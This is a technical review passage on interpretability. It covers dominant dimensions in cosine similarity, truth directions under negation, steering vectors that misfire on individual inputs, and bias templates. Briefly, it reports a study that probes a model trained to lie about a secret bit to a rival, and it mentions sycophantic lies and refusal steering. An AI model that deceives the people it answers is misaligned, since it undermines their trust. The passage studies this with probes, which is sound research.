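Rules that favour large values have the opposite weakness, because a large value may be unrelated to the property of interest. The massive activations described earlier are an example. They often occur at the first token, and single values can reach the thousands (Parupudi, 2026, *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*).

The first token is often a marker that starts every text. A model that processes text from left to right computes this token's activation from the token alone, so the activation is the same in every text that starts with it. It therefore carries no information about how those texts differ, but it can still determine the pooled score.

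Suppose this token scores 50 on a probe and no other token scores above 10. The maximum is 50 for every text, so the probe can't tell the texts apart. Softmax pooling with c = 1 gives almost the same result, because the first token's weight is at least e⁴⁰ times that of any other. The mean is less affected, although the token still raises a short text's score more than a long one's.

A probe trained with the first token included can learn to give it a low score, but a direction estimated from other tokens, such as last tokens, may give it a high one. Sadeghi and Becker avoided this problem by leaving the first token out, so their poor results with the maximum must have another cause.

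### When a few dimensions dominate

A few dimensions can dominate in the same way, even if no single token is unusual. The cosine of two vectors u and v is a sum with one term per dimension,

cos(u, v) = Σ u(i)v(i) / (|u||v|),

so an analyst can calculate how much each dimension contributes. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, did this for 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia in four early language models. They found that one to five of the 768 dimensions, which they call rogue dimensions, often dominated the result. The most extreme case was XLNet, where one dimension supplied more than 99% of the average cosine in two late layers. In the final layer, its top dimension had a mean of 180, while the others averaged −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

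With these numbers, two unrelated tokens would have a cosine of about 0.99 if the large dimension were constant. Averaging over tokens raises the cosine further, because the mean of 100 tokens keeps the large dimension's value of 180 while independent variation in the other dimensions shrinks to a tenth. Two unrelated texts of 100 tokens would then have a cosine above 0.999.

A constant dimension pushes all cosines towards 1 but needn't change which pairs are most similar, whereas a dimension that varies a lot can change this ranking. Timkey and van Schijndel checked this by removing the top dimension and recalculating the cosines. The new cosines explained only 2.8% of the variance in the original ones in XLNet's final layer, and 4.6% in layer 11 of BERT. The original cosines in these layers therefore reflected one dimension far more than the other 767.

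The models' predictions depended on these dimensions much less than the cosine did. Timkey and van Schijndel set each dimension to zero in turn and measured how much the predicted words changed. The rogue dimensions, which dominated the cosine, did not have the largest effects, although the mismatch was smaller in BERT's final layer. These dimensions were strongly related to a token's position and to punctuation.

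They also found a simple remedy, which is to standardise each dimension (subtract its mean and divide by its standard deviation). After this, cosines agreed better with human ratings of word similarity, and the late layers no longer looked much worse than the early ones. Bommasani and colleagues had explained weak results in late layers by saying that a word's vector varies more from sentence to sentence there. Rogue dimensions are another cause, and using more sentences wouldn't remove them.

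Newer models can have the same problem, but many don't. Parupudi compared cosine with 18 other measures of similarity on 19 models that turn texts into vectors, using seven datasets. In nine of the models, a single dimension held more than 1% of the total variance, and the best alternative beat cosine by an average of 0.055 in rank correlation with human labels. For the other ten, the gain was 0.001. The more effective measures limit the influence of large values, for instance by comparing the rank order of the dimensions.

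The share of variance in the largest dimension predicted the gain well, with a rank correlation of 0.86 across the 19 models. How a model was trained was less predictive. E5-Mistral has a dominant dimension even though it was trained for use with cosine similarity, which multilingual BERT was not, and multilingual BERT has no dominant dimension. Mean pooling wasn't the cause either, since models that use it fell throughout the range.

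When Parupudi removed the directions with the most variance, cosine recovered most of what it had lost on the nine affected models and changed little on the others. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because removing a direction also removes any other information it carries.

Extreme tokens can interfere with standardisation. Suppose one of 100 tokens has a value of 1,000 in some dimension, while the rest vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The standard deviation over all 100 tokens is then about 100. Dividing by it shrinks the variation among the other 99 tokens to a hundredth of its size, so the dimension has almost no effect on comparisons between them. Dropping the extreme tokens before calculating the means and standard deviations avoids this problem.

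## What if a model encodes the same property in opposite ways in different sentences?

When a signal changes sign from one sentence to another, removing extreme tokens and dimensions doesn't help. Researchers ran into this problem while looking for a "truth direction" in a model's activations, which would separate true statements from false ones. A direction that works almost perfectly on ordinary statements can score false statements above true ones when they contain "not". Averaging over both kinds of statement solves this, but it also removes a signal that the model does represent, and what remains may not be a single concept of truth.

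### The algebra of negation

A statement can be affirmative or negated (its polarity) and true or false, which gives four groups. Within each polarity, the difference in means (true minus false) gives a truth direction: t(A) for affirmative statements and t(N) for negated ones. Half their sum and half their difference are

t(G) = [t(A) + t(N)] / 2 and t(P) = [t(A) − t(N)] / 2,

so t(A) = t(G) + t(P) and t(N) = t(G) − t(P). The general direction, t(G), is what the two polarities share. The polarity-dependent direction, t(P), is what changes sign between them.

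Here is an example with invented activations of two numbers each:

| Statement | Activation | Score with t(A) | Score with t(G) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. (true) | (1, 2) | 10 | 2 |
| Paris is in Japan. (false) | (−1, −2) | −10 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Japan. (true) | (1, −2) | −6 | 2 |
| Paris is not in France. (false) | (−1, 2) | 6 | −2 |

The affirmative statements give t(A) = (2, 4) and the negated ones t(N) = (2, −4), so t(G) = (2, 0) and t(P) = (0, 4). An analyst who used only affirmative statements would get t(A), which scores the true negated statement below the false one. The general direction, t(G), classifies all four statements correctly.

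Along t(A), the score of true negated statements minus that of false ones is

t(A) · t(N) = |t(G)|² − |t(P)|²,

which is 4 − 16 = −12 in the example. A direction estimated from affirmative statements therefore ranks negated ones backwards whenever t(P) is longer than t(G). If the two are equally long, it can't separate negated statements at all.

Averaging removes t(P) completely only if affirmative and negated statements have equal weight. If a fraction q of the statements are affirmative, and half of each kind are true, the difference in means is t(G) + (2q − 1)t(P). In the example, this direction still ranks false negated statements above true ones if more than 62.5% of the data is affirmative.

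The polarity-dependent direction tracks whether the statement would be true without the "not", or something correlated with that, such as how closely the two names are associated. In the table, the second number is positive for both statements that pair Paris with France and negative for both that pair it with Japan, so the direction doesn't just track the word "not".

For affirmative statements, that label is identical to truth, so affirmative data alone can't show which of the two a probe has learned. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this complete agreement between labels "perfect aliasing" and demonstrates it with a game in which a model should report a secret bit (0 or 1) correctly to an ally and falsely to a rival. In a version of Gemma-2-9B that learned to do this, a truth probe fitted on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals,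 while a probe fitted on both had an AUROC of 1.000.

The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, and the prompt stated the bit, so the probe may have decoded a copy of it. Aliasing does not always cause a reversal. In two other models, which gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, the probes fitted on allies scored 0.815 and 0.969 on rivals.

### How the balance shifts between layers

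Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, studied how Llama 2 models represent simple true and false statements about cities, Spanish words and numbers. In the early layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction from false to true for statements about cities was opposite to the direction for their negations. The two directions were roughly at right angles at layer 12 and lined up in later layers.

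Marks and Tegmark suggested that the model represents truth and also something like "close association", which correlates positively with truth in affirmative statements and negatively in negated ones. Likewise, the text's log probability in the 70-billion-parameter model correlated with truth at 0.85 for city statements and −0.63 for their negations. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, the model gave France the highest probability of any country.

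In *Truth is Universal* (2024), Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler proposed that truth occupies a two-dimensional space containing a general direction and a polarity-dependent one. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi say in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) that the earlier paper analysed a single layer. They followed both directions through all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction explained about 0.38 of the truth-related variance and the general one about 0.1. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each explained about 0.33. By layer 16, the general direction explained more and the polarity-dependent one was fading. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional space reflects a stage in the model's processing, not a universal property of truth directions. If the two directions are roughly at right angles,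 together they explain only about half of the truth-related variance at layer 7 and two-thirds at layer 12, so two dimensions don't fully capture it at either layer.

The algebra implies that a probe trained on affirmative statements should give reversed scores on negated ones while t(P) dominates, and transfer well once t(G) does. Poulis and colleagues observed something close to this. Their probe trained on affirmative city statements had an AUROC near 0 on the negations in layers 4 to 10, then transferred well in the middle layers. Its AUROC on affirmative statements was nearly perfect from layer 4 onward, so testing it only on those would not have revealed the reversal.

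Differences between layers may also explain part of an apparent difference between models. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. The probes did no better than chance on any topic in Llama-2-7B, but they did better than chance on four topics in Llama-3.1-8B and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Bao and colleagues infer that more capable models represent truth more consistently.

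But they tested only one layer per model, and for Llama-3.1-8B it was layer 12, where the two directions are about equally strong in the instruction-tuned version. A probe trained on affirmative statements should perform close to chance there, and might have succeeded on more topics a few layers later. The trend across models may still be real, but comparing the models at every layer would give better evidence for it.

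### Finding the polarity-dependent direction without labels

In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) measured the same reversal in a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. A direction fitted on affirmative facts had an AUROC of 0.981 on other affirmative facts and 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction reached 0.954 on the negated facts. The directions for the two polarities had a cosine of −0.415, so they were partly opposed.

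Vicidomini then recovered the polarity-dependent direction without polarity labels. The method subtracts one activation from the other in each pair of statements that differ in truth, then finds the direction u along which the squared differences are largest, which is the first direction of a singular value decomposition. On a mixture of affirmative and negated pairs, u had a cosine of 0.959 with t(P) and only 0.157 with t(G).

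This result follows from squaring. If the data contain equal numbers of affirmative and negated pairs, and we ignore noise, the method looks for the u that maximises

[t(A) · u]² + [t(N) · u]² = 2[t(G) · u]² + 2[t(P) · u]².

Opposite signs cancel in a mean but not in a sum of squares. If t(A) and t(N) have the same length, then t(G) and t(P) are at right angles and the method returns whichever of those two is longer. With a cosine of −0.415 between t(A) and t(N), t(P) would be about 1.6 times as long as t(G), so the method would return t(P).

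So the method that avoids cancellation finds the stronger signal, but that signal ranks negated statements backwards when used to measure truth. Averaging with truth labels removes it and keeps the weaker signal, which is the one the analyst wants. These polarity results come from one small model, although Vicidomini studies 14 models in other experiments and uses a permutation test to account for having chosen the best layer.

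### Are "true" and "false" opposites?

A difference in means assumes that truth and falsehood are two ends of one line. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) question this in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*. They added statements about invented places, medicines and words, which a model has no basis for calling true or false. They trained separate probes for "is true", "is false" and "is neither" on 16 models.

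In every dataset, the cosine between the directions for "is true" and "is false" was above −1, the value for exact opposites. The pair's effective rank averaged 1.93, where 1 means that both directions lie on one line and 2 means that they are fully independent. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that models encode truth and falsehood as related but distinct signals.

However, the third group could produce much of this result. Suppose the mean activations are (1, 0) for true statements, (−1, 0) for false ones and (0, 2) for neither. The true and false means are exact opposites, but an "is true" probe has to separate true statements from both other groups. If its direction is the mean of the true statements minus the average of the other two means, it is (1.5, −1), and the direction for "is false" is (−1.5, −1). Their cosine is −0.38. The finding is good evidence that one line can't represent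 all three groups, but weaker evidence that one line can't represent true and false statements alone.

### One concept or several?

The general direction, t(G), may isolate a concept of truth that the model applies to every statement, in which case t(P) is irrelevant variation that averaging removes. Or the model may have one signal for the truth of affirmative statements and another for the truth of negated ones, and t(G) may be only the average of the two signals.

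Accuracy can't distinguish these explanations. Suppose the model has two separate signals, so that t(A) = (2, 0) and t(N) = (0, 2). Then t(G) is (1, 1), which classifies all four groups correctly even though the model has no general truth signal. The same numbers could come from a general signal along (1, 1) and a polarity-dependent one along (1, −1). Marks and Tegmark saw directions at right angles in layer 12, which either explanation could produce.

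A linear score built only from association and the presence of "not" can't classify all four groups. It would need a positive weight on association to rank true affirmative statements above false ones, and a negative weight to do the same for negated statements. A direction that works for both polarities must therefore use something the model has computed from association and negation together. Separate signals alone also can't explain the early layers, where the two directions point opposite ways rather than at right angles.

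Interventions can distinguish the remaining explanations, because each predicts a different effect of adding t(G) or t(P) to the model's activations:

| What later layers use | Adding t(G) | Adding t(P) |
|---|---|---|
| One general truth signal | The model calls more statements of both kinds true | No effect |
| Association, combined with "not" later | No effect | More affirmative statements called true, fewer negated ones |
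| Separate signals for each polarity | The model calls more statements of both kinds true | More affirmative statements called true, fewer negated ones |

### What interventions show

Marks and Tegmark ran part of this test. They gave models statements about Spanish words, each followed by "This statement is:", and shifted the activations along a difference-in-means direction computed from the city statements. An effect of 0 means the shift changed nothing, and 1 means the model labeled false statements true as confidently as it labels true ones, or the reverse.

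| Source of the direction | Model | False made true | True made false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative city statements | 13B | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Affirmative and negated | 13B | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Affirmative city statements | 70B | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Affirmative and negated | 70B | 0.81 | 0.95 |

Including the negations removes t(P) from the direction, and the shift became more effective in all four comparisons. If the model relied on association, removing t(P) should have destroyed the effect. If it used separate signals for each polarity, the averaged direction would contain only half of the affirmative signal, so its effect should have shrunk. The results therefore favour a general signal at the layers tested. But all the test statements were affirmative, so we can't tell from this experiment how either direction affects negated ones.

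Marks and Tegmark were surprised that the same remedy failed for comparisons of numbers. In the 13B model, adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements reduced the effects from 0.71 and 0.79 to 0.26 and 0.53. A likely reason is cancellation, because true statements separated from false ones in opposite directions in the two sets. In the 70B model, the direction was the same in both sets, and the effects hardly changed.

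Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, intervened separately on polarity and on its combination with other information. They gave models an assumption, such as "John did not visit PlaceA", and a claim, such as "John visited PlaceA", and asked whether the claim must be true, must be false or can't be determined. If both sentences describe the same event, the answer depends on whether their polarities agree. Knowing only one polarity doesn't help predict the answer, just as association alone doesn't help predict truth when half the statements are negated.

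They learned a small set of directions for each quantity, then replaced the part of one prompt's activation along those directions with the same part from another prompt. At the last token of the claim in Qwen3-8B, swapping the claim's own polarity changed the answer as predicted in 88% of cases on the hardest check, and swapping the agreement between polarities did so in 99.9%. At the token where the model answers, these rates were 13% and 99%. The separate polarities were thus identifiable near the words that express them, while their combination remained identifiable up to the answer. This resembles the shift from t(P) to t(G) across layers.

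The parallel is imperfect, partly because the task concerns truth relative to a given assumption, not facts the model has stored. At the answer, agreement between polarities also can't be distinguished from the decision to answer "true" or "false". And the swaps didn't work properly when the other prompt described a different event. Swapping in the same agreement value should then have left Qwen3-8B's answer unchanged, but it did so in only 11% of cases at the claim and 0.1% at the answer. Doan and colleagues therefore don't claim that the model represents agreement in the same way in every context.

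For simple negation, the evidence favours a general truth signal from the middle layers onwards. In the early layers, averaging isolates a weak signal and hides a different, stronger one. Swapping t(G) and t(P) separately, in both affirmative and negated statements and at several layers, would test this more directly.

Many other interventions show that a direction affects the output without showing what it represents. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports that steering along difference-in-means directions switched the model's true and false labels in almost all cases, except in Qwen. In *From Directions to Cones*, Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) found sets of up to five directions at right angles to one another that flipped nearly all answers in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They optimised these directions to turn "No" into "Yes" when added and "Yes" into "No" when removed. The result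 could mean that truth has several dimensions, but a direction that merely favoured the word "Yes" could have the same effects.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad measured how much steering with several probes changed the probability of a correct word relative to a random one. The effect was 0.439 for their "is true" direction, 0.411 for the method of Bürger and colleagues, which models truth and polarity together, and 0.155 for the plain difference in means. This suggests that the difference in means is a poor way to find a direction the model uses. However, they took the absolute value of the effect for each combination of model and dataset before pooling, so a direction that raised the correct word's probability in half the combinations and lowered it in the others could score as well as one that always raised it.

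### Differences beyond negation

The case for several concepts of truth is stronger when statements differ in more than polarity. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) compared five kinds of truth, including definitions, facts about fiction and ethical judgements. Probes trained on one kind generally worked on the others, but not on sycophantic lies, where a model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on every kind did well on all of them, including these lies.

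Ying and colleagues extracted directions that worked for all kinds of truth, removed them from the activations, and looked for directions that worked for only one kind. They found both in the same model, so finding a general direction doesn't rule out specific ones.

They steered Llama-8B along each direction on 1,024 factual questions and measured the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of a wrong one. The specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, making the correct answer about 5% more likely relative to the wrong one, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07, making the correct answer about 7% less likely.

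These effects are small, and all the questions were factual, which favours directions from factual datasets. The specific direction for sycophancy did more harm than the general one. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may combine the specific ones, and that only the specific ones affect what the model writes. If so, the average would be useful for detecting falsehoods but not for correcting them.

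The wording of the prompt can also change the truth direction. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a statement and "Answer:" after it, the truth directions for simple facts became almost perpendicular to those from the statement alone. The mean of two perpendicular directions of length 1 has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so a direction averaged over both prompts would match neither closely.

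## Does a steering vector that works on average work on each input?

A steering vector that works on average usually doesn't work on every input. In experiments on Llama 2 7B Chat, steering vectors strengthened the intended behaviour on average but weakened it on about a third of the test inputs. Researchers average over training pairs to build the vector and over test inputs to evaluate it, and either average can hide large differences among the individual pairs or inputs.

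### How contrastive activation addition works

Contrastive activation addition, Panickssery and colleagues' method, builds a steering vector from pairs of prompts that differ only in the answer letter at the end. In an example from Braun, the behaviour is short-sightedness, and the question offers a choice between 10 dollars now and 100 dollars after a week. For each question, the difference d is a layer's activation at the short-sighted answer's letter minus its activation at the patient answer's letter. The steering vector is the mean of these differences, s = (d₁ + … + dₙ) / n. To steer, the researcher gives the model a new question that stops just before the answer letter and adds λs to the same layer's activation, where λ sets the strength.

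To measure the effect, researchers use logits, the scores that a model gives to every possible next token before converting them into probabilities. The logit difference, m, is the logit of the letter that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the other letter. The effect of steering on one input is

Δm = m(steered) − m(unsteered).

An effect of 1 makes the short-sighted answer about 2.7 times as likely relative to the patient one. If Δm is negative, the input is anti-steerable. The sign of Δm doesn't show which answer the model gives. For example, if m rises from −3 to −1, the effect is 2, but the model still prefers to wait for the 100 dollars.

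The published result is usually the mean of Δm over test inputs, or the slope of the mean logit difference as λ increases.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured the effect of steering on individual test inputs from 40 datasets, using Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. The effects varied widely within every dataset, and in several datasets nearly half the inputs were anti-steerable, meaning that the vector had the opposite of its intended effect. The effects tended to form a single cluster where steering worked well and often formed two where it worked poorly, sometimes with one below zero.

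The answer format explained much of this variation in some datasets but little in others. Tan and colleagues had randomised which letter stood for the behaviour so that the vector wouldn't simply encode "A" or "B", but steering still worked better with one of the letters. It worked better when B was the intended answer in a dataset about accepting changes to the model's goals, and when A was the intended answer in one about self-awareness. Datasets with yes-or-no answers had a similar bias, more often towards "Yes".

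This can happen even when the training data are balanced. Suppose a vector raises the logit difference by c through its effect on the behaviour, and also shifts it by b in favour of the letter A, whatever A stands for. The total effect is c + b when A is the intended answer and c − b when B is. With c = 0.5 and b = 1, these effects are 1.5 and −0.5. The mean over a balanced test set is 0.5, which looks like modest success even though half the inputs are anti-steerable. Balancing the training data removes the letters' average contribution to the vector, but b also depends on how later layers process the rest of the vector.

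Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested whether better training prompts would make steering more reliable. They built vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat from seven types of prompt, which differed in whether they included an instruction, five worked examples or the answer letter. Averaged over behaviours, every type raised the logit difference, and none was clearly best. But each type also lowered it for between 29% and 43% of test inputs.

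The share of anti-steerable inputs ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours. For the six behaviours that responded worst, steering had a negative mean effect on some prompt types, which is not visible in the average over all 36 behaviours.

Different prompt types could produce vectors for the same behaviour that pointed in quite different directions, with cosines between 0.07 and 0.86. These vectors tended to succeed on the same behaviours, but not always on the same inputs. Braun's thesis, which covers these experiments in more detail, reports that for some pairs of prompt types, inputs that responded well to one vector tended to respond badly to the other. An input may therefore be anti-steerable with one vector but not with another for the same behaviour.

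### When the training pairs disagree

Braun looked for the cause of this unreliability in the training pairs. The thesis uses layer 13 activations from 250 pairs for each of the 36 behaviours. It measures directional agreement as the cosine between each pair's activation difference and the mean difference. Behaviours with higher average agreement had larger steering effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs.

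When the individual differences point in different directions, they partly cancel, which also makes their mean, the steering vector, shorter. For the behaviours that were easiest to steer, the individual differences were about twice as long as their mean. For the hardest, they were more than four times as long. If the differences for a behaviour have similar lengths, their average cosine with the steering vector is about 0.5 for the easiest behaviours, so a typical difference is about 60 degrees away from it, and less than 0.25 for the hardest.

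More training pairs would probably not help. For most behaviours, a vector built from 100 pairs already had a cosine above 0.9 with one built from 500. The 100 pairs were a subset of the 500, which raises the cosine, but if the differences were pure noise, it would be only about √(100/500), or 0.45. The mean is therefore well estimated for these behaviours, but it isn't close to most of the individual differences.

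The simplest explanation would be that the pairs form two groups whose differences point in opposite directions. Braun found that the lengths of the differences had a single peak for every behaviour, and concluded that multi-modal distributions weren't the cause. But v and −v have the same length, so lengths can't rule out opposed groups. Directions are better evidence. For the behaviours that were hardest to steer, the differences were widely scattered, some at right angles to the mean, whereas two clearly opposed groups would produce a cluster of strongly negative cosines. This suggests scatter rather than opposed groups, although two groups with a lot of variation inside each could look similar.

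It's also unclear whether agreement between the differences causes good steering. They agreed much more closely when the prompts included an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour. With an instruction and no answer letter, vectors from ten pairs had cosines above 0.9 with the vector from the full set, yet these vectors steered no better than the others. This is likely because every difference contained the same contrast between two instructions, which would increase agreement whether or not the model represents the behaviour consistently. Agreement is therefore more useful for comparing behaviours than for choosing between types of prompt.

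Braun also found that behaviours were easier to steer when the activations for the two answers lay farther apart along the steering vector. For behaviours that were hard to steer, the two groups overlapped. They hardly overlapped along directions that classifiers had learned from the same activations, but this is weak evidence that a better steering direction exists. Each behaviour had 1,000 activations with 4,096 dimensions each, and when there are more dimensions than activations, a classifier can almost always separate two groups, even if the labels are random.

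### Results on newer models

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, confirmed that agreement predicts the average effect in newer models. They used 38 datasets and six models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. The correlation between directional agreement and steering success was between 0.63 and 0.82, depending on the model. A signal-to-noise ratio did slightly better overall, at 0.69 to 0.82:

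ratio = |s|² / (total variance of positive activations + total variance of negative activations).

Unlike directional agreement, this ratio doesn't depend on how the examples are paired. In a simulation where Bhattarai and Alhanai knew the true direction of a feature, the ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the mean difference matched that direction. This supports the idea that steering fails when the mean misses the right direction. However, they measured success by the slope of the mean logit difference, so we can't tell from their results for how many inputs the logit difference moved the wrong way.

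Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) report in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* that even the average effect can have the wrong sign. They built vectors from 20 pairs per behaviour in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For three of the four behaviours, the vector steered at least one model the wrong way.

Part of this evidence is weak. The score is the probability of a target word minus that of an opposite word, and the formula doesn't subtract the unsteered model's score. By this measure, random vectors steered 60% to 86% of inputs the wrong way in most conditions. If the score measured change from the unsteered model, that share would probably be closer to half.

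The evidence from generated text is stronger. Adding a vector meant to make Qwen2.5-7B refuse harmful requests more often cut its refusal rate from 78% to between 36% and 44%. Subtracting the vector at one of the layers also lowered the rate, to 68%, so a simple sign error doesn't explain the drop. The vector seems to have disrupted refusals whether it was added or subtracted.

Azizi and colleagues trace the problem to a small part of the vector. They estimate the directions along which a slight change to the vector alters the model's output most, and remove the vector's components along 15 of them. This removes 1% to 5% of the vector's squared length, and its cosine similarity with the original stays above 0.97. The trimmed vector raised Qwen's refusal rate to between 88% and 98%, and outperformed the original in all 25 conditions they tested on generated text. Two almost parallel vectors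 can therefore have very different effects, which a measure of directional agreement would not detect.

### Directions that detect a concept but steer against it

In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) computed difference-in-means directions for individual attention heads. Some of these directions detected a concept almost perfectly but had the opposite of the expected effect on the model. In Qwen 2.5 14B, one head's direction detected wealth-seeking with an AUROC of 0.97, but the model chose wealth-seeking answers less often as the researchers added more of it.

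These inverted steering vectors have a negative average effect over inputs, so an analyst who tests the head separately can see the problem and reverse the sign. Torop and colleagues found three in each of 15 combinations of model and concept. They picked the strongest examples on one set of questions and confirmed them on another. Inverted vectors therefore occur in all the models they tested, but we can't tell how common they are.

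Summing over heads would hide the inverted heads, where steering lowers the score instead of raising it. The heads in a layer all add their outputs to the same vector, so for small changes the effect of steering several heads is roughly the sum of their separate effects. Suppose steering each of five heads raises a score by 0.4, and steering each of three others lowers it by 0.5. Steering all eight raises the score by only 0.5, and an analyst would conclude that the concept is hard to steer. Reversing the steering direction for the three inverted heads would raise the score by 3.5.

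The same could happen inside an ordinary steering vector. The mean difference at a layer's output is a sum of contributions from the attention heads and other components, and some of these may counteract the rest. Torop and colleagues studied only directions for separate heads, so this remains to be tested.

They tested a method called inference-time intervention, which steers the heads that best detect a concept and uses the same sign for all of them. Before steering, they checked how each head's direction affected later heads, and reversed it if it made those heads' activations look less like the concept. This improved the results in 27 of 30 experiments, by between 0.9% and 138%. The three exceptions were all in Qwen. On 90 directions with a known effect, half of them inverted, the check got the sign right 82% of the time, so it probably reverses some directions by mistake.

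### Is the mean the best single direction?

In one sense it is. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, prove that no other single vector is closer to the activation differences in average squared distance. For any vector v,

mean of |dᵢ − v|² = mean of |dᵢ − s|² + |s − v|²,

and the right-hand side is smallest when v = s. But the first term doesn't go away. If the differences all have the same length and are R times as long as their mean, it is a share 1 − 1/R² of their squared length. With the ratios that Braun measured, that is about 75% for the behaviours that were easiest to steer and over 94% for the hardest. The best single vector can still be a poor match for most inputs, and Im and Li note that it needn't be the best for each one. The proof also concerns distances between activations, which may not correspond to changes in behaviour.

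Im and Li compared the mean difference with other directions on seven behaviours in a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model. The table gives the average probability of the intended answer for three of the behaviours and for all seven.

| Behaviour | Mean difference | First principal component of the differences | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 85.7% | 64.3% | 79.5% |
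| Self-awareness | 64.9% | 36.2% | 40.3% |
| Survival instinct | 61.7% | 54.5% | 43.1% |
| Mean of all seven | 71.1% | 53.0% | 56.2% |

Principal component analysis does badly because it subtracts the mean from the differences, which discards what they have in common, and then finds the direction along which they vary most. If every difference were identical, the mean would match each one exactly and there would be no principal component to find.

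However, the comparison may exaggerate the gap, because Im and Li scaled each principal component to length 1 and multiplied it by at most 3, but left the mean difference at its natural length. Some of the weaker results could come from adding a shorter vector in a reasonable direction.

Sadeghi and Becker avoided this problem by comparing directions at an equal side effect, which they defined as the change in the model's predictions on unrelated sentences. They compared the mean difference with directions that also account for how much activations vary within each group. For sentiment, a direction between the mean difference and the best detector steered 27% to 56% more strongly than the mean difference. This advantage shrank or disappeared when they used the same kind of text to estimate the direction and to test it. The mean difference is therefore a good default for a single vector, but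 both comparisons again average over inputs.

### Choosing a direction for each input

If no single vector suits every input, one remedy is to use several. *IDEEA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts each attention head's positive and negative activations separately, into two to six clusters each. It then matches each negative cluster with a positive one so that the resulting directions are as parallel as possible. For each new input, one version of the method uses the direction closest to the input's activation.

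In four of six models, this version scored higher than inference-time intervention, which uses one direction per head, on questions that invite common misconceptions. The score combines truthfulness and informativeness. In Llama 2 7B, it was 0.567 without steering, 0.509 with one direction per head and 0.785 with the chosen direction. The model refused to answer 37% of the questions without steering, 31% with one direction per head and 8% with the chosen direction. Wang and colleagues think that truthful answers form several groups, such as confident statements, careful hedges and refusals, and that a single direction can push too many answers into one of them.

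The new method's lead over its best competitor depends heavily on the smallest of the six models, Gemma 2 2B. Averaged over all six, the new method improved on the unsteered score by 34%, and the competitor, which applies one fixed transformation to every input, improved on it by 17%. But the new method more than doubled Gemma 2 2B's score. Without that model, the average gains are about 20% for the new method, 21% for the competitor and 6% for one direction per head. Choosing between directions still looks better than using only one, but a fixed transformation that does more than add a constant vector may work just as well.

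Choosing the vector more freely for each input can also make the results worse. When Wang and colleagues combined the positive and negative clusters nearest to each input, instead of keeping the matched pairs, scores fell in all six models. Each cluster contains fewer examples than the whole dataset, so its mean is noisier. Keeping the directions nearly parallel probably limits the damage.

Other methods compute the change for each input directly:

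- *Learning to Steer* (2025), which deals with models that process images as well as text, writes a separate pair of contrasting prompts for each input. Because such prompts aren't available in normal use, it then trains a predictor to estimate the vector from the input.
- *HyperSteer* (2025) trains a second network to generate steering vectors. Its best version uses the model's activations on the user's prompt as well as a description of the desired behaviour.
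- *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) multiplies selected numbers in an activation by a factor instead of adding a constant, so the size of the change depends on the input.

Tests of such methods can also involve averaging. In *MetaSteer* (2026), the change to an activation depends on both the concept and the input. To check whether these changes amount to one fixed direction, the paper averages them over inputs and computes the cosine between their average and the ordinary mean-difference vector. A low cosine shows that the method departs from that vector on average, but a high one wouldn't show that it treats all inputs alike. Suppose the change is (1, 3) for half the inputs and (1, −3) for the other half, and the mean-difference vector is (1, 0). The average change is also (1, 0), which gives a cosine of 1, although the cosine for each input is only 0.32.

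## Do sentence templates average bias away or invent it?

The effect of a steering vector can reverse between inputs, and so can a measured social bias. A model may do better with men's names in one sentence and with women's names in another that means nearly the same thing. Researchers usually measure such bias by filling in templates, which are fixed sentences with a slot for a name or other word, and reporting an average. A quirk of wording can look like a bias of the model if they use too few templates, but opposite biases can cancel out if they average over many.

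### From word lists to sentences

In the Word Embedding Association Test, with target words X and Y (say, men's and women's names) and attribute words A and B (say, career and family words), the score of a target word w is

s(w) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B,

and the effect size is

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together).

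Suppose two men's names score 0.10 and 0.06 and two women's names score 0.04 and 0. The means differ by 0.06 and the standard deviation of all four scores is 0.036, so d is about 1.66. Dividing every score by ten leaves d unchanged, because d measures the gap between the means relative to the spread of the scores. With groups of equal size, d reaches its maximum of 2 when all the words within each group have the same score. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (2019) points out that with one word in each target group, d is 2 or −2 whatever the words are.

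To test significance, the analyst shuffles the target words between X and Y many times and counts how often the shuffled difference exceeds the real one.

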